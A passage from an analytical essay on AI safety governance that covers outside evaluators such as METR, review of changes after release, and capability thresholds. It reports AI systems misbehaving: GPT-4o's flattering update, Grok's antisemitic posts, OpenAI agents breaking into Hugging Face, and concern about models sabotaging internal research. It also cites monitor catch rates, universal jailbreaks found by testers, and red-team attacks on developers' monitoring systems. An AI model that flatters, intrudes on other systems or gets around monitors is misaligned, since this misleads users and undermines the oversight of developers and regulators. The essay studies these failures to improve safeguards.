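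Other effects are harder to trace. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its February report, so the review process probably improved the text. Anthropic declared that its automated-research threshold had been met five days after METR published its November review. The review may have contributed, but Anthropic gave its own reasons. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's monitoring system. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They were more like factory inspections than the report reviews were, because the reviewers tested the safeguards themselves. The strongest evidence that reviews matter would be a developer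 holding back a model because of one.

### Access, independence and familiarity

METR's access to Anthropic has improved a great deal. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it did neither. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

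But reviewers with more access have also had to keep more secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the removals mattered. Outsiders get a better-informed verdict than before, but they have to take much of it on trust, which makes METR's independence more important.

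The pseudonymous writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's rules exclude housemates and partners but not friends.

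METR's published disagreements are some evidence against the charge that it approves whatever Anthropic writes. It is also well funded, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it can't buy access to unreleased models, and a developer that dislikes its findings can withdraw that access. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, and the October terms did not change that.

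The device study also raises a concern about familiarity. Six people who sit in a developer's offices every day will become far more familiar with it than an FDA investigator on a third visit. They need some of that familiarity, since an AI developer's systems are hard to understand from outside. In the study's appendix, familiarity did no apparent harm when another investigator had inspected in between, so one compromise would be for Anthropic to alternate METR with a different evaluator for each Risk Report. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would make rotation easier,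 since a new team could rerun the previous team's tests and compare the results.

### Audit duties and proposals

California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an independent audit. The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Signatories are expected to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help create more.

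The voluntary proposals of 2026 are more ambitious. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a resident team of evaluators continuous access, so that they can check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have similar access, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to change.

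An audit law could easily end up closer to Responsible Care's certificates than to bank supervision. Anthropic's yearly third-party check of its procedures is a poor model for measuring risk. If a law required only this kind of audit, nearly every developer would probably pass. To learn more, a legislature would need to have someone other than the developer choose the auditors, rotate them regularly, and publish graded findings instead of a pass or fail. It would also need to give a regulator the power to act on bad findings.

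## Review of changes made after approval

Inspections, certificates and system cards describe a product as it was on a particular date. Companies keep changing their products after that, and even a small change can make the earlier evidence outdated. Many industries therefore practise management of change, which requires someone to review a change to an approved system before it takes effect. It is one element of process safety management, and it is a procedural commitment because the decision to change something triggers the review.

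### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and killed 28 workers. The official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), attributes the explosion to a temporary pipe that staff had designed, built and installed within four days.

The plant heated cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in six linked reactors, each slightly lower than the last. In late March the fifth reactor leaked, and staff found a crack about six feet long. Managers decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth and restart as soon as possible.

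The openings were 28 inches wide, but the widest suitable pipe on site measured 20 inches. Staff checked that a straight pipe of that width could carry the flow and withstand the pressure. But the openings were at different heights, so the pipe they built had two bends, with flexible bellows at each end. Under pressure the bent pipe tended to turn, which pushed the bellows sideways, a load they weren't designed for. Nobody calculated these forces or read the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned against using two bellows out of line without proper support. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and the pipe rested on scaffold poles.

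Staff tested the pipe for leaks at 9 kilograms per square centimetre, although the plant's safety valves wouldn't open until the pressure reached 11. The inquiry concluded that a strength test to the British standard would have gone above 11 and almost certainly broken the pipe, preventing the disaster. Instead the pipe lasted two months, until a start-up exposed it to harsher conditions than before.

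The inquiry found no sign that anyone had knowingly taken a risk. The works engineer had left and nobody had replaced him, and the senior managers were chemical engineers who didn't recognise a mechanical problem. They could have called an experienced engineer at one of the plant's owners, but they didn't. One engineer at the meeting worried about restarting before anyone knew what had caused the crack. He also sketched a firm support for the pipe, but he didn't insist on it and nobody built it.

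Other changes may have contributed. Turney explains in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the crack came from treated cooling water, which staff had sprayed on the reactor to dilute an earlier leak. They had also switched off the reactors' stirrers to save power. Some later writers suspect that water then mixed suddenly with the hot cyclohexane, causing a jump in pressure that a sound plant would probably have survived. If they are right, a review that considered each change separately could have missed their combined danger.

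### The steps of a review

Flixborough had no management of change procedure. A US plant that wanted to make the same change today would have to go through roughly these steps, based on OSHA's *Process Safety Management* (2000):

1. An engineer describes the change and how long it will last, in this case a pipe with two bends that will stay until the reactor returns.
2. The engineer gives a technical basis for it, including calculations for the bent pipe and its bellows.
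3. Reviewers ask how the change could hurt someone, for example if the pressure rises as far as the safety valves allow.
4. A person with the authority to refuse decides whether the work can go ahead.
5. The plant updates its operating instructions and trains the operators, who may need to keep to a lower pressure.
6. Before restart, someone checks that the finished work matches the design. At Flixborough, this check could have revealed that the support in the engineer's sketch was missing.

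The plant can skip the review for a "replacement in kind", a part that meets the original design specification. A new reactor of the old design would qualify, but a bent pipe in its place would not. The pipe would need review even though it was temporary, since AIChE (2004), the American chemical engineers' institute, advises plants to review temporary changes as rigorously as permanent ones.

These steps only help if the people involved know enough to spot the problem. Flixborough's managers thought the pipe was a routine plumbing job, and they might have written just that if they'd had a form to fill in.

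### Recalls caused by software changes

Recall records for medical devices give some idea of how often changes cause failures. According to FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the agency analysed 3,140 recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 (7.7%) to software. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after its first release. A review before the first release could not have caught these defects, because they didn't exist yet.

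Manufacturers may change the same software many times, so the higher number of recalls from changes doesn't mean that a change is riskier than a new product. If each product had one original release and five later changes, the original releases would account for 50 recalls and each round of changes for about 38 (192 / 5). A single change would then be somewhat safer than a first release. The FDA doesn't say how many changes manufacturers made.

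The figures also don't show whether reviewing changes prevents recalls. The FDA's requirement to validate software took effect only in June 1997, near the end of the period, and the agency doesn't report how many of the 192 faulty changes had gone through a review.

The FDA explains that software changes need review because "a seemingly small local change may have a significant global system impact." For instance, making an infusion pump's display refresh faster might delay its alarm. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to work out which other parts a change could affect and to test those again, which engineers call regression testing. It also recommends that people who didn't work on the change review it.

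### Approving changes in advance

If every significant update needed a new application to the FDA, companies would have a reason not to improve their AI devices when new data made that possible. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a new device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the plan's three parts: a list of the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests and required results for each change, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A change that isn't on the list, or that fails its tests, may need a new application.

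Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, has such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an update had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears). The developers had to test the update on patients whose data they hadn't used in training and confirm that it was no worse than the old version for particular patient groups.

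This works well for a product with one job and a clear measure of success. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan doesn't permit new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Developers of general-purpose AI routinely do both. A manufacturer can also include only the changes it foresees when it applies, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes as a serious limit for innovative AI devices.

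Few manufacturers have used the option so far. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. With so few devices, it will probably be years before recall data can show whether changes made under a plan are as safe as changes the FDA reviews individually.

### OpenAI's flattering update

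On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and could also encourage their anger or impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. In a longer account published in May, OpenAI said that its automated tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also checks new models for severe risks. But none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether those doubts alone justified holding the update back, and chose to release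 it.

The A/B test was a poor way to detect flattery because people often enjoy it. Nurses might similarly prefer an infusion pump with a quieter alarm, even if the alarm were easier to miss.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust test results over its testers' doubts. He is probably right, although the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. If testers have doubts about 20 updates in every 100, and only two of those 20 are really bad, acting on every doubt means 18 unnecessary delays. But delaying a chatbot update by a few days does little harm compared with giving a bad one to hundreds of millions of people.

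The update also combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have led the model to flatter people. As with the theory about the stirrers at Flixborough, reviewers would have had to consider the changes together to see the problem.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. The new tests should catch another flattering model. The promise could catch more kinds of fault, including ones nobody has thought to measure, but only if managers are willing to delay a release because of testers' concerns.

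A predetermined change control plan would not have stopped this update. If OpenAI had written one in early 2025, the plan would presumably have used the company's existing tests, and the update did well on those.

### xAI's promise to review changes

While OpenAI was withdrawing the update, it also edited GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the flattery. A system prompt contains the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. The developer can change these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so a mistake in them can reach users just as quickly.

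In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change that had bypassed its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier incident in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that incident on an employee's unapproved change.

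xAI made three promises on 15 May, which VentureBeat quotes. It would publish Grok's instructions, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. On 8 July, less than eight weeks later, Grok posted the antisemitic messages on X described earlier. According to xAI, the code change behind them had brought back old instructions and was live for about 16 hours.

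The three promises did not do equally well:

- xAI did publish Grok's instructions, so outsiders could see some changes. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on a new one that told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Publication let people criticise that instruction, but it didn't prevent the posts.
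- The monitoring team either missed the antisemitic posts or took a long time to stop them, if the change was live for 16 hours.
- It is unclear whether xAI kept its promise about review. It didn't say that anyone had bypassed the review in July, so the faulty change may have passed it. In that case the lesson would be that xAI's reviewers didn't look for the right problems, or that the rule didn't cover that part of the code.

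These events are a before-and-after test of a promised procedure, and the result is discouraging, but it rests on very few incidents. The public knew of two bad changes to Grok's instructions in the first four and a half months of 2025. At that rate, there would be about 0.8 more on average in the next eight weeks, with a 45% chance of none (e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45). So even if nothing had gone wrong by July, that would have been very weak evidence that the new checks worked.

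There is also no comparison company, and the checks may have stopped other bad changes that the public never heard about. But companies usually make such promises just after something has gone badly wrong, and things often improve after an unusually bad period whatever the company does. That should have made the new checks look more effective than they were, yet the July failure was worse than the one in May. The promise probably didn't make Grok safe to change, though it may have made changes somewhat safer.

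### What counts as a change to an AI system

A capability threshold wouldn't have prevented any of these failures, because a model doesn't need dangerous capabilities to flatter someone or post insults. xAI changed only the instructions and code around its model. OpenAI's check for severe risks gave no grounds for stopping the GPT-4o update, because flattery didn't make the model any better at designing weapons. Counting this as a failure of thresholds would be unfair, since none of these failures came close to the severe harm that OpenAI's framework covers.

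Changes to a model's permissions can also increase severe risks, and can matter as much as changes to the model itself. If a model can plan a cyberattack, giving it an internet connection and a tool for running code may let it carry one out. Letting a model do more without a person checking can also increase the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, independently of the other steps. Over a task of 20 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰). If the developer lets the same model work for 1,000 steps before anyone checks, the chance is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

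AI developers could adapt the idea of a replacement in kind by skipping the review only when the earlier safety tests clearly still apply:

| Change | Do the earlier tests still apply? |
|---|---|
| Running the same model on faster chips | Probably, if its answers stay the same |
| Rewording its instructions | Often not, since one sentence can change its opinions or tone |
| Giving it a web browser | Not if testers tried it without one |
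| Letting it work for hours without approval | Not if the tests covered only short tasks |
| Running hundreds of copies that can send each other messages | Not if testers studied one copy at a time |

Some rules already cover changes to existing AI systems as well as new models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as a new feature that makes the earlier safety report inapplicable. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a company makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, unless the company defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

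These rules let the developer decide, at least at first, whether a change is significant. The same weakness let OpenAI release GPT-4.1 without a system card, and the managers at Flixborough would have failed at this step too, because they didn't think the pipe was a significant change. A safer rule would require every change to a model's training, instructions, tools or permissions to get at least a brief review from someone who didn't make it. The developer would then decide only how thorough the review is. Developers that change their products every day would find this a nuisance, but they could automate much of the testing and save the longer reviews for changes that give a model new powers.

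## Capability thresholds and what happens when they are reached

Reviewing every change takes staff time even when the system couldn't do serious harm. A threshold commitment reserves that effort for dangerous models. For the commitment to reduce risk, the developer has to complete six steps, and a mistake at any of them can leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

### Six steps from threat to safeguard

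GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, is a good example because the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes most of the steps in detail.

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who could do serious harm and how. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack on a large scale or avoid detection. The danger is that the developer leaves a threat out. OpenAI had concentrated on people misusing its models, yet in July 2026 its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

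The developer then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. OpenAI describes this level in words. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores instead, according to METR. A score leaves less to argue about, but a model can reach the threshold score without being dangerous, or be dangerous in a way the benchmark doesn't measure.

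OpenAI can't directly test whether a model could break into well-defended companies, because that would mean attacking some, so it uses three evaluations as substitutes. The first consists of professional hacking puzzles. In the second, CVE-Bench, the model must find and exploit flaws in web applications. In the third, it must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. All three are easier than attacking a real company. The simulated network, for example, has no defenders who might notice the attack. OpenAI therefore treats good results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

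A poor result on one evaluation can therefore keep a model below the threshold, so small differences matter. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for a High rating. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each. If it tested both models this way, the newer one succeeded about three more times in 102 attempts. The standard error of the difference would then be about 4.5 percentage points (√(0.90 × 0.10 / 102 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 102)), so chance could easily explain the gap. OpenAI also considers other evidence, and this score may not have determined the rating.

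Someone then has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold, but it couldn't rule this out, so it treated the model as High. The choice of default can determine whether a developer adds safeguards. If the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, a developer using OpenAI's default will add them, while one that waits for proof of danger won't.

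As safeguards, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests, set up a monitor to block dangerous conversations, tracked suspicious accounts, and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity.

Finally, someone has to check that the safeguards work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts, and only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on many harmful requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78% of requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

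OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its testers had found did not justify delaying the release, partly because it had other safeguards. That may be right, since someone who needs 200 tries gives the people monitoring for suspicious accounts many chances to notice. But OpenAI promises in its framework only that safeguards will "sufficiently" minimise the risk, so it can decide what test results are good enough after seeing them.

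If each of the six steps independently had a 90% chance of going right, the whole commitment would work only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Nobody knows the real figures, and caution at one step can make up for weakness at another. For example, a developer that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger doesn't need its tests to be as accurate.

### The case for thresholds

Threshold commitments let a developer spend safeguard money only on the models that are dangerous enough to need it. Suppose a developer trains ten models a year, one of which could help someone build a weapon, and a full set of safeguards costs $20 million per model. Protecting all ten would cost $200 million. A company that would refuse to pay that might well pay $20 million to protect the dangerous one, and it could spend some of the difference on making that one set of safeguards much better.

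Threshold commitments also specify a result, unlike Responsible Care's vague goal of cutting waste. A developer that has promised to protect a model against theft by criminal gangs can't keep that promise by holding a meeting or publishing a report. Engineers know what they have to build, and they have a reason to start early if they expect the next model to cross the threshold, because the company can't sell it until they finish.

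Breaking such a promise also reveals more about safety than publishing a Risk Report late. Outsiders can easily see that a report is late, but the models may be just as safe as before. If a developer declares a model dangerous and releases it without the promised safeguard, it exposes the public to a danger it has acknowledged.

Capability thresholds also make political agreement easier, because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who doubts that a chatbot will ever be able to help a terrorist loses little by promising to add safeguards if one becomes able to.

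I find these arguments persuasive when developers can measure the danger and afford the safeguards. Older industries have long experience measuring dangers.

### Thresholds for chemicals and medical devices

In the chemical industry, thresholds determine which plants have to follow safety procedures. OSHA's process safety management rule applies to any process with at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine, for example, or 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. Inspectors can tell whether a plant is past the threshold by checking how much it holds. A plant with 1,400 pounds of chlorine doesn't have to follow the rule, which gives managers a reason to keep less on site. That usually makes a leak less serious, though more frequent deliveries add their own risks.

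A threshold can use a quantity that is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. In *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the US Chemical Safety Board examined 167 serious accidents between 1980 and mid-2001 that involved uncontrolled chemical reactions and together killed 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the EPA's process safety rule covered.

OSHA chose the reactive chemicals on its list based on how unstable each one is by itself. But many substances that are stable by themselves become dangerous when heated or mixed with something else. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that regulators should consider combinations of chemicals and the conditions in which plants use them. AI developers face the same problem when they test a model without the tools it will later use.

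For medical devices, the threshold is a risk class. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, can go on sale without an FDA review. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, usually need 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, usually need premarket approval, which requires much stronger evidence that the device is safe and effective.

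*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) looked at how the devices in 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Eighty (71%) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had premarket approval, and eight (7%) had been exempt from review. Zuckerman and colleagues argued that the FDA should apply strict review to more devices.

These figures don't include the number of devices that reached the market by each route. Cleared devices had 3.8 times as many recalls (80 versus 21), so their recall rate was higher only if there were fewer than 3.8 times as many of them. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year and gives premarket approval to only a few dozen new ones, so the strictly reviewed devices almost certainly had the higher rate. The FDA reserves strict review for the riskiest devices, so the higher rate doesn't show that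 strict review causes recalls. To find out whether it prevents them, researchers would have to compare similar devices that went through different routes.

The raw count is still useful in one respect, since products below a threshold can account for most of the serious failures because there are so many of them. A regulator that looked only above the threshold would then miss most of the harm.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

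In May 2025, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make biological, chemical or similar weapons. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards active. It hadn't established that the model was past the threshold, but it couldn't rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

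Some of the safeguards were classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon. Others made the model's weights harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. If the weights took up 1 terabyte and the limit were 1 megabyte per second, copying them out would take more than eleven days, which would give security staff time to notice.

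There is decent evidence that the threshold changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic reports that it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with its policy, and that some other companies then built similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, because the work needed help from many teams that had other priorities. Both sources have a stake in the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. But their accounts describe a particular safeguard and explain how the commitment led to it, which most evidence about safety frameworks does not do.

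Less encouragingly, Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees who can get access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic may have had a good reason. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard meant, and protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available.

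Even so, the change weakens the claim that a threshold commitment specifies a result. If Anthropic had kept the wider standard and failed to meet it, it would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or openly break its promise. It avoided that choice by narrowing the standard first. Checking whether a developer has kept a threshold commitment therefore requires the text from before the model was ready, as well as the text in force at release.

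Nobody knows how much risk the safeguards removed. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish.

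### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI put safeguards in place against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for instance by sabotaging research inside the company. The group said this requirement applied to any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have these safeguards.

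OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

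OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant, and the extra condition makes some sense, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour would struggle to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. But OpenAI explained this reading in the system card it published with the model, so nobody outside the company could have known about it beforehand. The condition was also hard to test. In its 2025 framework update, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy among the areas where it was still working on threat models and evaluations, and in February 2026 it still had no robust test and relied on substitutes.

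The system card reports that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This is some evidence that the model can work for a long time, which makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to accept, although doing this for a tester is different from pursuing a plan against the developer's wishes.

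OpenAI also used different defaults for cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It couldn't rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model had it. It had no reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but assumed that the model lacked it. The safeguards against misuse were ready, but those against misbehaviour were not. OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model only after the fact, and it admitted that this would not have been adequate for the report on internal safeguards that its framework describes. I suspect that the difference in readiness influenced the decision, though nothing OpenAI has published proves it.

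The disagreement has legal consequences because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A law like this gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder to break. A similar dispute arose in July, when Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model appeared to have met the Critical threshold.

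### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic both assumed that a model had reached a threshold when they had a safeguard ready. A threshold that requires a company to stop work is a harder test of its commitment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company slowed down when early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical. Anthropic, however, removed its promise to pause before it had to act on it.

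Anthropic's old promise was always somewhat weaker than it looked. GovAI points out that a footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the first version of the policy, this exception covered only an extreme emergency. The February 2026 rewrite kept the ASL-3 protections as an unconditional commitment, but turned stronger protections, such as protecting model weights from hostile governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

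Besides the risk of falling behind less careful competitors, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. It could add a safeguard as a precaution, but uncertain results made a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.
- The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, so Anthropic couldn't count on help from regulation when it reached the higher thresholds.
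- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards those thresholds would require. The research organisation RAND had judged that its highest level of security for model weights, designed to resist the most capable state attackers, was not yet possible.

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop even if other developers did not. That would have greatly harmed the company and, in his view, done little for the public. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it did.

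Any threshold commitment in which the developer does its own measuring has a serious problem, because the developer is tempted to find that a model is just below the threshold. The temptation is strongest at the most dangerous thresholds, where the penalty for crossing is largest and a mistake would do the most harm. Ambiguous evidence makes this worse, because an honest employee can lean towards the convenient answer without saying anything false.

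Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Some said that its employees had described the policy as binding, and that people had relied on it when they chose where to work. They argued that if a company can drop a commitment once it becomes hard to keep, the commitment was only a statement of intentions. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal, and that a voluntary pause had never been one of its main goals. The critics and Karnofsky may both be accurate about what they understood at the time, but Anthropic benefited for more than two years from people reading the policy as binding, and didn't do enough to correct them.

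GovAI raised a more practical objection. Breaking the promise to pause by releasing a dangerous model would have caused an outcry, and pausing would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. GovAI was still less alarmed than some critics because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

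Anthropic could also have addressed the pressure that Karnofsky describes by letting an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing it would still have had the same consequence, but the people affected by that consequence would not have made the decision. This wouldn't have solved the problem of competitors, though, and in early 2026 few outside organisations could have made that judgement.

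Events later that year give a rough test of Karnofsky's argument. The new policy's automated-research threshold is essentially one of the old policy's higher thresholds. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold, on evidence that was open to dispute. This is consistent with the idea that removing the penalty made it easier to be frank. It is also what the critics had feared, because Anthropic then imposed a 14-day limit on one use of its new models instead of a halt. If METR is right that the models may have met the threshold by mid-July, the company wasn't especially quick to admit it, even without the old penalty.

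### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

If competition makes thresholds too hard to honour, one remedy is for every developer to have the same ones. Lehane (2026) called for this on OpenAI's behalf in September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress for mandatory capability-based rules and asked governments to agree on when development should slow down or stop. He wrote that developers should put the safety standards first if they can't meet them without slowing the growth of capabilities.

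OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had already suggested how to measure progress towards such limits. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. Developers train a model to guess the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving each possible token a probability. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

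log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects important new capabilities to appear at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Unlike with existing thresholds, developers wouldn't have to predict every threat in advance, and they would know before reaching the limit what they had to achieve to pass it.

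The score also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −1,050 for each. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.81, while one that divides it into 1,500 scores 0.70 and appears to have reached the limit. Developers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, as long as they all used the same passage and none of them had trained on it.

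Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the more fundamental objection that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses later training, including the methods that teach models to reason through problems. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, as does Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called it a natural one to track and to build limits around.

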